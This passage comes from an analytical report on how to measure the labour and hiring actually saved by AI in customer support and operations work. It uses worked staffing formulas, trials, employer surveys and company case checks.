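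Repeat contacts help reveal these failures, but they miss customers who give up or phone instead of returning to the chat. In the Alibaba data, 38% of customers came back within three days in the assistant trial and 43% within seven days in the agent trial. These rates cover different periods, so they cannot be compared to judge whether service got better or worse between the trials.

Cases per worker comes closer to measuring labour, but it can fall when the model takes over the easy cases, even if the company needs fewer hours in total. It can also rise because staff rush, or because they handle the same problem twice and the software counts it as two cases.

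Suppose a support centre receives 10,000 new problems a month and replaces its chatbot with one that makes it harder to reach a person. All the problems eventually get solved.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| New problems | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Repeat contacts | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Total contacts | 11,000 | 12,500 |
| Contacts kept away from staff | 2,200 (20%) | 5,000 (40%) |
| Contacts handled by staff | 8,800 | 7,500 |
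| Staff minutes per contact | 6 | 7 |
| Staff hours | 880 | 875 |

The share of contacts kept away from staff doubles, but the centre saves only five hours. This is because more customers come back after the chatbot fails to help them, and the contacts that reach staff take longer now that the easy ones are gone. An extra minute per contact is realistic, since Alibaba's workers needed about a fifth more time after a technical problem. Contacts per staff hour fall from 10 to 8.6, which makes the staff look less productive, although they solve about as many problems per hour as before. To avoid both mistakes, the centre should divide all staff hours by the number of problems solved.

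### Asking workers how much time they save

A survey is cheaper than a trial and can cover work that no software records. However, workers have to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they can be badly wrong. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, bases this warning on a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of the tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

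The 19% slowdown is out of date because AI tools have improved a great deal since it was measured. METR tried to update it with a trial of 57 developers that began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most.

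Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who had also been in the earlier trial and 4% less among new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Becker and colleagues think AI probably saved developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but they regard their data as only very weak evidence of how much more. An insurer could run such a trial more easily because it can assign claims to handlers instead of letting them choose.

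Speed gains may also overstate the labour saved. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made work three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data that a simple chart could show. The dashboard might have taken days to build by hand, but nobody would have spent those days on it. This is less of a problem for a claims handler with a fixed queue, though it could affect optional work such as writing longer case notes.

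The higher value estimates may be exaggerated. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected.

Surveys can also show opposite trends. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). In METR's survey, the median estimate of the gain in value rose from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026. The surveys covered different people and questions, and METR's respondents estimated the 2025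 figure from memory. Still, the tools are unlikely to have become so much less useful while becoming more capable. Developers may have got used to them and changed what they counted as a saving.

Alibaba's assistant allows a rough comparison of opinions and measured results in operational work. Five months after the trial, the company surveyed workers who had used the assistant. Among the 93 respondents with the highest performance rank, 68% agreed that its suggestions made them faster and 61% agreed that the suggestions improved their service. In the trial, however, the highest-rated workers had not finished chats significantly faster, and their ratings had fallen. The survey was anonymous, the groups were not identical, and workers may have learned to use the assistant better by then. Still, the company would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the trial if it had relied on the survey.

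METR now considers surveys flawed but useful alongside other evidence. It recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers themselves. For its *Independent Assessment* of the AI developer Anthropic in November 2026, METR combined employee surveys with interviews and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). An insurer can similarly combine sources by timing a sample of claims and using a survey for work its software doesn't record, such as phone calls. National figures on hours saved often aren't checked against other evidence in this way.

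## Converting saved labour into hires avoided

A labour saving of 20% rarely reduces hiring by 20%. A company hires to fill the gap between the staff it needs and the staff it still has, so the effect on hiring depends on how fast the workload is growing and how many people leave.

### The calculation

Let H be a team's headcount at the start of the year, g the growth in cases over the year, a the attrition rate and s the labour saving, meaning the percentage fall in labour per case. By the end of the year the team needs H(1 + g)(1 − s) people. Of those it started with, H(1 − a) are still there. The difference is the number it has to hire:

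**hires needed = H(1 + g)(1 − s) − H(1 − a)**

If the result is negative, the team has more people than it needs and the number of hires is zero.

Suppose a support team of 400 people loses 20% of its staff while its workload grows by 15%. Without a model, it would need 460 people and have 320 left, so it would hire 140. With a model that saves 20% of the labour, it would need 368 people and hire 48, avoiding 92 hires without dismissing anyone.

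As long as the team still needs to hire, the number of hires avoided is H(1 + g)s, or 400 × 1.15 × 0.2 = 92. Attrition doesn't affect this result if the same number of people leave with or without the model. But the model may change attrition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer support workers left after they received an AI assistant. If attrition here fell to 15%, the team would hire only 28 people and avoid 112 hires, 20 of them because more people stayed.

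In the original example, a 20% labour saving cuts hiring by 66%, because hires are a small part of the total staff. A large cut in planned hiring is therefore easy to mistake for an equally large saving in labour. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) mentions a company that cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90% after introducing an agent to check documents. In the example, a labour saving of about 27% would cut hiring by 90%.

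Most of the effect comes in the first year. If the workload and attrition continue at the same rates and the model does not improve, the team will hire 129 people in the second year instead of 161, avoiding 32 hires. A company that claimed 92 every year would be counting the same saving repeatedly.

The formula also leaves out new employees who quit within the year. If one in ten does, the company has to hire about 156 people without the model and 53 with it. It then avoids about 102 hires, although the team is still only 92 positions smaller than it would have been without the model.

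*Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes a monthly version of this calculation. The planner estimates how many people the centre will need by the time new recruits finish training, subtracts the current staff who will still be there, and hires the difference. Recruitment and training often take two or three months, so the planner has to guess the labour saving in advance. If the team of 400 hires 48 people but the model saves only 15%, it will be 23 people short. Anyone who looks only at headcount will mistake those 23 vacancies for hires avoided.

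### When attrition is no longer enough

The team needs no hires at all when the staff it needs equals the staff it has left, or H(1 + g)(1 − s) = H(1 − a). Solving for s gives the largest saving that attrition and growth can absorb:

**s = 1 − (1 − a) ÷ (1 + g)**

For the example, this is 1 − 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 30%. With a 40% saving, the team would need 276 people and have 320. The company can avoid only the 140 hires it would have made, so it would have 44 more people than it needs. It could dismiss them, transfer them or wait for the surplus to disappear, which would take about five months if the workload kept growing and people kept leaving at the same rates.

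| Workload growth | 10% attrition | 20% attrition | 50% attrition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −10% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 15% | 22% | 30% | 57% |

The table gives the largest saving a team can absorb in a year without having surplus staff. Gans and colleagues report that turnover exceeded 50% a year in many call centres, so some centres could have halved their labour in a year without dismissing anyone. A shrinking team with low attrition could not absorb a saving that large without dismissals.

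The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the team of 400 makes its whole saving within three months, attrition and growth can absorb only about 9%. If experienced staff resign while the model takes over the simplest cases, the company may also have to recruit for the difficult work even though it has too many people for the easy work.

### Choosing the baseline

Companies often measure hires avoided against their hiring plan. Suppose the company expected the workload of the team of 400 to grow by 25%, and so planned for 500 people and 180 hires. The workload actually grew by 15%, and the team hired 48 people. The company would report 132 hires avoided, but 40 of those were avoided because the workload grew less than expected. Each percentage point of overestimated growth adds four hires to the reported figure.

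Errors of this kind are common. Koole and Li (2021), in *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning*, write that planners consider a 5% forecast error the gold standard, but that errors are often much larger, especially in long-term forecasts. In the example, a 5% error in the final workload equals 23 people, a quarter of the true effect. Koole and Li also suspect that most call centres plan capacity with rough estimates rather than calculations.

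Some numbers in a plan may be targets. Gans and colleagues explain that managers often negotiate the assumed turnover and handling time, for example by setting a goal of reducing turnover by 3%. If the plan assumed turnover of 17% and the true rate was 20%, the plan would include 12 too few hires and understate the effect of the model.

The date of the plan matters too. A plan that already allowed for a 10% labour saving would call for 94 hires at the correct growth rate, and the company would seem to have avoided only 46.

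The usual correction is to redo the plan with the actual workload and attrition. The baseline should also include improvements that would have happened anyway, such as the yearly gain of about 3% in JPMorganChase's operations before the recent acceleration. If labour per case in the support team would have fallen by 3% without the model, the team would have needed 446 people instead of 460, and the number of hires avoided falls from 92 to 78.

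Using the actual workload to estimate hiring without the model overstates the hires avoided if the model caused some of the growth. Suppose the workload would have grown by 15% without the model, but grew by 25% because faster service attracted new customers. The team needs 400 people and hires 80 with the model, and would have hired 140 without it, so the model avoids 60 hires. Applying the 25% growth to both cases would give 100 hires avoided, but 40 of those people would have been needed only to serve customers who came because of the model.

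Call counts can also overstate the workload. When a centre has too few staff, callers hang up and ring again, which adds to the count. A company that hired too few people could then appear to have more work, and therefore more hires avoided. Koole and Li suggest averaging the number of calls received and the number answered. This assumes that half of the people who hung up called again.

### Staff needed to cover the peaks

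Even with the right baseline, a 20% fall in working time may not reduce the number of staff needed by 20%. Calls arrive unevenly, so a centre with only enough staff for the average workload would have an ever-growing queue. To prevent this, it needs enough staff that some are idle part of the time.

Planners often estimate how many with Erlang C, a formula named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang. If A is the hours of calls that arrive per hour and N is the number of agents (here, people who answer calls), the probability that a caller has to wait is

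**P = X ÷ (X + Y)**

where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A), and Y is the sum of Aⁱ ÷ i! for every whole number i from 0 to N − 1. The share of callers who get an answer within T seconds is

**1 − P × e^(−(N − A) × T ÷ average call length in seconds)**

Call Centre Helper's *Erlang C Formula*, a guide from a trade website, uses the example of a centre that receives 200 three-minute calls an hour, or 10 hours of calls per hour. The centre wants to answer 80% of them within 20 seconds. Suppose a model closes a fifth of the calls and the rest still take three minutes each. The last column shows the same formula applied to the remaining 8 hours of calls.

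| Agents on the phones | Answered within 20 seconds without the model | Answered within 20 seconds with the model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | The queue keeps growing | 67% |
| 11 | 39% | 82% |
| 12 | 64% | 91% |
| 13 | 79.6% | 96% |
| 14 | 89% | 98% |

Without the model, the centre needs 14 agents, because 13 would just miss the target. With the model it needs 11, a cut of 21%, but only 82% of callers then reach someone within 20 seconds, down from 89%. To keep service at least as good as before, it needs 12 agents, a cut of only 14%.

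The guide assumes that holidays, illness, training and meetings take up 30% of paid time, so the centre needs 20 people on the payroll to have 14 on the phones, and 18 to have 12. A 20% saving in call time reduces the number needed on the phones from 14 to 12, which frees two positions rather than four (20% of the payroll).

Large teams lose much less of the saving. Gans and colleagues explain that the number of spare agents needs to grow only with the square root of the workload. In one of their examples, a centre with 400 hours of calls per hour needs about 34 spare agents, or 434 in total. By the same rule, it would need about 350 agents after a 20% saving, which is 19% fewer. This advantage disappears if the company divides the calls into many small queues by language or product and doesn't let staff move between them.

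Erlang C is an approximation. It assumes that callers never hang up, and it leaves out short unscheduled breaks, which greatly affect waiting times according to Koole and Li. Erlang C matters less for claims, invoices and emails, which can wait for hours or days, so staff can work through them in quieter periods. Saving time on this work should therefore reduce staffing more than saving the same amount of time on calls.

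### Small teams and fixed shifts

Companies hire whole people, so saving a fraction of a job may not avoid a hire. If a model saves 20% of the work in an office of four people, it frees 0.8 of a job, but the office still employs four until the workload grows or someone leaves. A company with 100 such offices could calculate that it had saved 80 jobs without having avoided any hires. It could use the spare time only by letting the offices share work.

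Minimum staffing can prevent any reduction in the number of employees needed. Suppose a freight company keeps one person at a help desk at all times, or 168 hours a week. If each employee is paid for 40 hours a week and spends 30% of them on holidays, training and other absences, each covers 28 hours and the desk needs six people. If a model halves the number of calls, the person on duty has more free time, but the desk still needs six people.

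To reduce hiring, the saving also has to come at the busiest times of day. Gans and colleagues describe a call centre where calls peaked in the late morning and again in mid-afternoon. A model that mainly handled calls at night would not reduce the number of people needed at those peaks. Full-time shifts make it harder to cut paid hours, because someone who comes in for the morning peak is still there when calls fall off at lunchtime. Part-time shifts can fit the peaks more closely, so a company that uses them may be able to turn more of the saved time into fewer paid hours.

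### Time spent on other work

Managers may decide to use the saved time for better service or more output. If they don't, staff will find their own uses for it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations that included customer support and office clerks. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks (people could give more than one answer). Chatbot use had no measurable effect on recorded working hours, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2%.

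This is good evidence that workers can save time without working fewer hours, but it comes from chatbots that people used as they saw fit. An agent that closes cases without a person leaves less work for staff, which makes it easier for a company to reduce staffing, though managers still have to decide to do so. BCG (2026), a consulting firm that sells advice on this problem, reports that 42% of frontline workers who regularly use AI say they save at least one working day a week, while 66% get little or no guidance on what to do with the time. The savings are self-reported and BCG has a commercial interest, but the lack of guidance is plausible.

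Alibaba's trial of an AI agent shows that the way work is assigned can keep saved time from reducing staffing. Wang and colleagues report that the company's software assigned chats without regard to how many a worker had already finished. Workers with the agent had about as many chats open at once as those without it. To turn the saved time into fewer hires, Alibaba would have had to give each worker more chats or schedule fewer people.

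The calculation can allow for all these losses by counting only the part of the saving that reduces the number of staff needed. If 60% of a 20% saving reduces staffing needs, the effective saving is 12%, and the team of 400 avoids 55 hires instead of 92.

### Records to ask for

An outsider checking a claim of hires avoided should ask for monthly records that start at least a year before the model was introduced and run to the end of the period the claim covers.

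| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the hiring plan, with its date and assumptions | Whether the plan already included the model, how much growth it assumed, and whether the company cancelled the positions or just failed to fill them |
| Number of cases, repeat contacts and average difficulty | How much the workload really grew, and whether the model caused some of the growth |
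| Departures and transfers | Whether attrition matched the plan, and whether people left the team for other jobs in the company |
| Contractor hours and overtime | Whether other people did the work (20 full-time contractors would reduce 92 hires avoided to 72) |
| Waiting times, backlog and errors | Whether the company saved staff by letting the service get worse |

Waiting-time figures should cover individual hours as well as monthly averages, because a centre can meet its monthly target while callers wait far too long on Monday mornings. If the company has no hiring plan from before it introduced the model, the outsider can estimate the baseline from cases per employee in earlier years. That estimate is less precise, but the company cannot inflate it by claiming afterwards that it had expected to hire more people.

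## Checking what employers say about their hiring

Outsiders rarely get the monthly records they would need to check an employer's claim that it avoided hiring people by using AI, so they usually rely on what employers tell interviewers, survey researchers and investors. These statements help show how common reduced hiring is and how it happens. They are much less reliable on how many hires AI prevented, because that number depends on an estimate that few employers explain.

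### Anthropic's interviews with its customers

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use its AI model, Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Ten said they had hired more, mainly to introduce AI tools.

According to Neely, about a third of the reductions came from leaving positions empty after people resigned. Most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. These reductions are harder to verify because the positions never existed, so their size depends entirely on the company's estimate of how many staff it would have needed. When a company doesn't replace someone who resigns, it has records of the departure and the old position.

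Six startups estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many people without AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. But without AI, a startup might have built a simpler product or failed to raise the money for so many salaries. It might then have employed about as many people as it does now and produced less, in which case using AI helped it avoid few hires.

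Counting only eliminated jobs also misses people who were not employees. Nine of the companies had cut outsourcing contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. One financial company dropped more than 100 offshore data and software contractors. Five other companies dismissed employees who firmly resisted using AI. Those dismissals were related to AI, but they don't show that AI could do the employees' work.

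One of Anthropic's customers, according to Neely, cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90% after introducing an AI tool to check documents. Huxiu describes the same figure as a hope. The company wanted reviewers to work twice as fast, but had trouble persuading them to take on twice the workload. Some finished a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers considered giving reviewers gift cards to speed them up.

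The two accounts are compatible if the company cut its hiring plan before it knew how much labour the tool would save. Suppose it has 100 reviewers, and over a year 20 of them leave and the number of documents grows by 80%. Without the tool, it would need 180 reviewers and hire 100. If the tool doubles their speed, it needs 90 and hires only ten, a 90% cut in hiring. If the tool saves only a quarter of the labour, it needs 135 reviewers and should hire 55. If it kept to its plan and hired ten, it would be 45 reviewers short, and unreviewed documents would pile up.

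Most of the uses that interviewees described were not meant to reduce staffing. Of the uses for which they identified a benefit, 55% increased the company's output or improved its products, 19% cut costs, and 7% benefited employees directly, mostly by removing tedious work. This is consistent with two-thirds of the companies hiring less, since a company that gets more output from its current staff needs fewer new people to grow. However, some of the extra output was work that nobody would have been hired to do.

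The two-thirds figure can't be applied to other companies. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy. The interviews left out companies that had tried Claude and given up on it, and customers may be polite about a supplier's product even in an anonymous interview. Managers might also underestimate the savings. One executive found that employees did not want to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they hoped to spend the ten hours a week they gained walking their dogs.

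### What surveys found about past hiring

Surveys with wider samples find that reduced hiring is much less common. Each August the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI. The bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers had used AI in the previous six months. Among the service firms that used it, 4% had laid people off because of AI, 15% had hired fewer people and 13% had hired more. Just over a third had retrained workers.

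The Census Bureau surveys a much larger sample of US businesses. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, summarises the results from November 2025 to February 2026, when 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. These percentages probably cover only businesses that used AI, because in the first round, two years earlier, 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of all businesses were using AI.

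| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Less because of AI | More because of AI |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 58 of its US business customers | Hiring | about 67% | 17% |
| New York Fed | Regional service firms that use AI | Hiring | 15% | 13% |
| Census Bureau | US businesses, probably only those using AI | Total employment | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Much of the gap between the last two surveys may come from their wording. The New York Fed counts firms that "hired fewer workers than they would have if not for AI use", while the Census Bureau asks how AI affected total employment. The hypothetical insurer that handles a third more claims with the same 125 people would otherwise have needed 167, so it has hired fewer people because of AI. But it could reasonably answer the Census question with either "decreased", since it employs fewer people than it would have without AI, or "no change",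 since it still employs 125.

Firms that use AI also differ greatly in how much they use it. In the New York survey, only 17% of workers used AI at the median service firm that had adopted it, and three-quarters of service firms described their investment as minimal to modest. Anthropic's customers probably include many more heavy users, so a higher share of them could plausibly report reduced hiring even if everyone answered accurately.

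The New York figures also understate how quickly reduced hiring has spread, because the number of firms using AI has grown. In August 2025, 40% of service firms used AI and 12% of those had reduced hiring, which is about 5% of all service firms. A year later, 61% used AI and 15% of those had reduced hiring, or about 9% of all service firms. The share that had hired more because of AI also rose, from about 4% of all service firms to 8%. The survey counts firms, so a firm that avoided one hire has the same weight as a firm that avoided 500.

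The share of AI-using service firms reporting layoffs was 10% in 2024, 1% in 2025 and 4% in 2026, which is too erratic to show a trend. AI tools improved throughout that time, so the fall after 2024 suggests that the 10% figure came from a few unusual firms or from respondents who interpreted the question loosely.

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, although 69% of the firms used it. Because the survey covered three years rather than six months, it could also pick up slower changes.

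A special survey of businesses worldwide by the data company S&P Global, covering roughly 2025, gave more negative results. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report a net balance of −5 percentage points, meaning the share of firms where AI had reduced employment was five points higher than the share where it had increased employment. The balance was −6 points in Britain, −2 in Germany and +9 in Italy. In the New York survey, the balance for hiring was −2 points. A net balance doesn't show how many firms changed employment at all. A figure of −5 could mean that 5% cut jobs and none added any, or that 30% cut jobs and 25% added them.

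Among large companies the balance was −8 points. De Lima and colleagues compare this with the 1,200 large companies in one of S&P's stock indices, 83% of which had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. They conclude that AI can't be the only cause of the reductions. That seems right, but 83% is surprisingly high and would need checking before anyone relied on it.

A count of districts is even harder to interpret than a count of firms. Ehsan (2026), in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs*, reports that the Federal Reserve's October field report found AI starting to cause job losses in five of its 12 districts. The Fed's report collects accounts from local business contacts, so it may pick up a change before the official statistics do. But a district could be counted because of only a few employers, and the number of districts doesn't measure the number of jobs lost.

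### What employers expect

Employers predict larger effects than they report, so a survey of expectations isn't evidence that hiring has already fallen. The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) found that 13% of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI in the next six months. Nearly a quarter of the firms that planned to use AI expected to hire fewer people. In August 2026, the share that had laid people off was 4%, and the share that had hired fewer was 15%.

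The forecasts covered the six months to about February 2026 and the later survey covered the six months after that, so this is not a clean test. But employers had made a similar mistake before. About the same share expected layoffs in 2024, and only 1% reported any when the bank asked again a year later. Firms may find it easy to imagine what AI could replace and forget how long it takes to reorganise the work. Still, they may not always overestimate the effect, since the tools are improving quickly.

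In March 2026, the Atlanta Fed asked executives, "how do you expect AI technologies to affect your firm's hiring levels" over the next 12 months, with separate questions for workers with and without degrees. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports an expected reduction of 0.8% for workers with degrees and 1.1% for those without. In professional and business services, the expected reduction for workers without degrees was 1.8%.

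A 1% cut in hiring is much smaller than a 1% cut in headcount. The hypothetical support team of 400 would have hired 140 people during the year to reach the 460 it needed by the end. Cutting that hiring by 1% avoids one or two hires, while ending the year with 1% fewer people avoids four or five. Barrero and colleagues describe the result for graduates as a fall in demand for workers and the one for non-graduates as a fall in hiring, so some respondents may also have confused hiring with headcount.

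The average probably hides large differences between firms. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Earlier in the year, US executives predicted that AI would reduce their headcount by an average of 1.2% over three years. That average could come from a 12% reduction at one in ten firms, if those firms were of average size, and no change at the rest.

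These forecasts also exclude jobs at companies that don't exist yet and any extra demand if AI makes people richer, so Barrero and colleagues think they are too pessimistic about employment growth. In the four-country survey, executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, whereas employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. Executives know more about hiring plans but may know less about how well the tools work in practice.

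Forecasts also differ by company size. In S&P Global's survey, the net balance for the year ahead was −13 points among large companies, +2 among medium-sized companies and +3 among small ones. Large companies have more people doing the same work, so a given labour saving is more likely to add up to whole positions. A survey that weights every firm equally could therefore show a balance near zero even if AI reduced hiring overall.

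### Checking three companies

Company reports can show output and staffing together, which surveys usually don't. The table summarises the figures for three companies that have linked AI to lower staffing in operational work.

| Company | Output | Staff | Role the company gives AI | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.H. Robinson | Productivity up more than 60% since the end of 2022 | About 17,400 at the end of 2022 and 13,800 at the end of 2024 | A major cause, together with Lean | A weak freight market, earlier overhiring |
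| JPMorganChase | Accounts per operations employee up 6% in 2025 | Operations staff fell | One of several causes | A rule against hiring, older automation |
| Salesforce | AI agents and people each handled about 1.5 million support conversations | Support staff fell from 9,000 to about 5,000 | The main cause | Transfers, earlier overhiring |

C.H. Robinson's productivity figure is measured from an unusual starting point. The freight broker's annual reports show that it had about 14,900 employees at the end of 2020 and added 2,500 over the next two years, during and just after the pandemic freight boom. Demand then fell, and in November 2022 the company announced about 650 job cuts. Average productivity drops when staff have too few shipments to handle and recovers when some of them leave, even if the software stays the same.

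If a tenth of the staff had been surplus at the end of 2022, their departure alone would have raised productivity by 11%. The gain left for AI, Lean and everything else would be 44% instead of 60%, which is still large. By the end of 2024, headcount was 21% below its 2022 level but only 7% below its 2020 level. An outsider trying to isolate the effect of AI should look mainly at productivity gains after 2024, because most of the surplus had probably gone by then. Total headcount is less useful after February 2025, when the company sold its European road freight business and the employees there left its payroll.

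JPMorganChase's figures are more modest and easier to believe. The bank forecasts a 10% cut in operations and account services staff over five years. This is often cited as an example of AI replacing bank employees, but the bank could achieve it without faster productivity growth. If accounts per operations employee rose by another 25%, as they did over the previous five years, the bank could serve 12.5% more accounts with 10% fewer people (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125). The cut would require a larger productivity gain than before only if accounts grew by more than 12.5%.

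In a 2025 podcast interview, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents meant it needed fewer people. Salesforce later said it had stopped routinely replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work, so the reduction of about 4,000 is not a count of people dismissed.

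Benioff's counts imply that AI agents handled about half of the conversations. Support staffing fell by 44%, a surprisingly large saving for a 50% automation rate. In the earlier invoice example, automating 70% of cases saved only 52% of the labour. Salesforce may have chosen its cases unusually well, or support staffing may have fallen partly for other reasons. When the company cut about 10% of its workforce in January 2023, Benioff said it had hired too many people during the pandemic.

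The number of conversations is also a poor measure of output. Customers may ask the agent small questions they would never have asked a person, so some of its 1.5 million conversations may have saved no labour.

### Amazon's forecast of hires avoided

Amazon's best-known hiring figure is a forecast from internal documents that The New York Times reported on in October 2025. The company's robotics team projected that automation would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027 and more than 600,000 by 2033, when it expected to be selling twice as many products. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

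The forecast contains assumptions about both automation and growth. Amazon had almost 1.2 million US employees at the time, and executives hoped to keep that number flat. If it did so by avoiding 600,000 hires, it would otherwise have needed 1.8 million people, so the robots and software would have to save a third of the labour. If sales grow by less than the company expected, comparing its later headcount with 1.8 million will overstate the effect of automation.

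The first target date, 2027, has not arrived. Amazon's worldwide headcount rose by about 1% in 2025, to nearly 1.58 million, which is consistent with the forecast because a company can avoid hires and still grow. The roughly 30,000 job cuts Amazon announced between October 2025 and January 2026 affected office staff rather than warehouse workers, so they don't confirm the forecast. Testing it would require the number of items shipped from US warehouses, the hours worked there, and an estimate of the productivity gain that would have come from improvements Amazon had already made.

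### Why employers credit AI or keep quiet

Amazon's explanation for its October job cuts changed within days. When it announced them, the company described AI as a transformative technology that required a leaner organisation. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for the moment, and attributed them to the company's culture. He said that rapid growth had left Amazon with too many layers of management.

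Managers have good reasons to prefer AI as an explanation for hiring less. Admitting to weak demand or overhiring may worry investors, while crediting AI suggests that the company will be more profitable with fewer people. A manager who has spent a lot on AI also needs to show a return. In the Atlanta Fed survey, planned spending on AI averaged about $2,000 per employee in 2026, up 50% in a year.

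Companies that sell AI have an additional reason to credit it with reducing their hiring, because their own staffing helps advertise the product. Salesforce sells the agents that Benioff credited. ServiceNow also sells AI software, and its finance chief told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". The statement may well be true, but outsiders can't test it without a number or a baseline. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes how researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for reporting that AI had reduced its own junior hiring, because the company was expected to list on the stock market.

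An official filing is more reliable about how many jobs a company is cutting than about why. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, told US regulators in May 2026 that it would cut its workforce by about 20%. Cloudflare tied the cut to a plan to speed up its move to an operating model built around AI agents, and warned of risks to the benefits it expected from AI. It was therefore describing jobs it believed it could do without, before it had shown that AI could handle the work. Such beliefs are sometimes wrong. The payments company Klarna and Australia's Commonwealth Bank both went back to using people for some of the work they had given to AI.

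Other employers have reasons to say nothing. Neely points out that a hiring freeze requires no announcement or consultation and gives nobody an obvious occasion to object. Companies also often need experienced employees to write a model's instructions and judge its output. One person Anthropic interviewed compared helping with an automation project to building their own coffin. A company that announced how many future hires it expected to avoid could lose its employees' help.

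Companies that announce layoffs probably overstate AI's role, because they have to give some explanation and AI is an attractive one. Unannounced hiring freezes are easy to miss. Confidential surveys can pick up some of them, but only if the person answering knows why the company didn't fill a position.

The easiest way to catch a false attribution is to compare the date of the job cuts with the date the system came into use. At Cabot Bank, 120 of the 180 positions had gone before the clerks could use the new imaging system. A company that cuts its support staff in March and introduces an agent in June can't credit the agent with saving the labour, although it may have made the cut because it expected the agent to work. Comparing cuts across teams also helps. If recruitment, marketing and warehouse teams shrank as much as the support team that received the agent, falling demand or a company-wide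 budget cut is a more likely explanation.

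## Finding work that moved elsewhere or came back

A fall in headcount after a company introduces a model can overstate the labour saved. Contractors, another department or customers may now be doing part of the work, and staff may be spending new hours supervising the model. The company may also have cut too many people, so that service gets worse until it hires again.

| What happened to the work | Signs to look for |
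|---|---|
| Contractors or another department took it over | Payments to outside suppliers rise, or another team's hours grow as this one shrinks |
| Customers do it themselves | Customers spend longer on each request, and more of them give up halfway |
| Staff supervise the model | Total hours fall much less than the time spent handling cases |
| Quality fell and the company hired again | Complaints, reopened cases and overtime rise, and then the company advertises similar jobs |

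When customers take over work, the company saves staff time, which can count towards hires avoided. But the model didn't do that work. If the hypothetical insurer makes customers type in the details of their repair bills, its handlers save the typing time, and an ordinary web form would have saved just as much.

Staff counts for one country can also miss work that moved abroad. Information Age reports that in 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India to replace hundreds of Australian workers it had dismissed months earlier. The bank's Australian headcount would show only the dismissals.

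### Commonwealth Bank's 45 redundancies

At the end of July 2025, the same bank wrongly declared 45 customer service jobs redundant in its call centres, which employed about 2,400 people. According to ITPro, the bank's reason was that a new AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) links 90 job cuts to the bot, including these 45.

The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. According to the union's account in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. On 21 August the bank withdrew the 45 redundancies and apologised. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", the Cootamundra Herald reports. The employees could keep their jobs,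 move to another part of the bank or leave.

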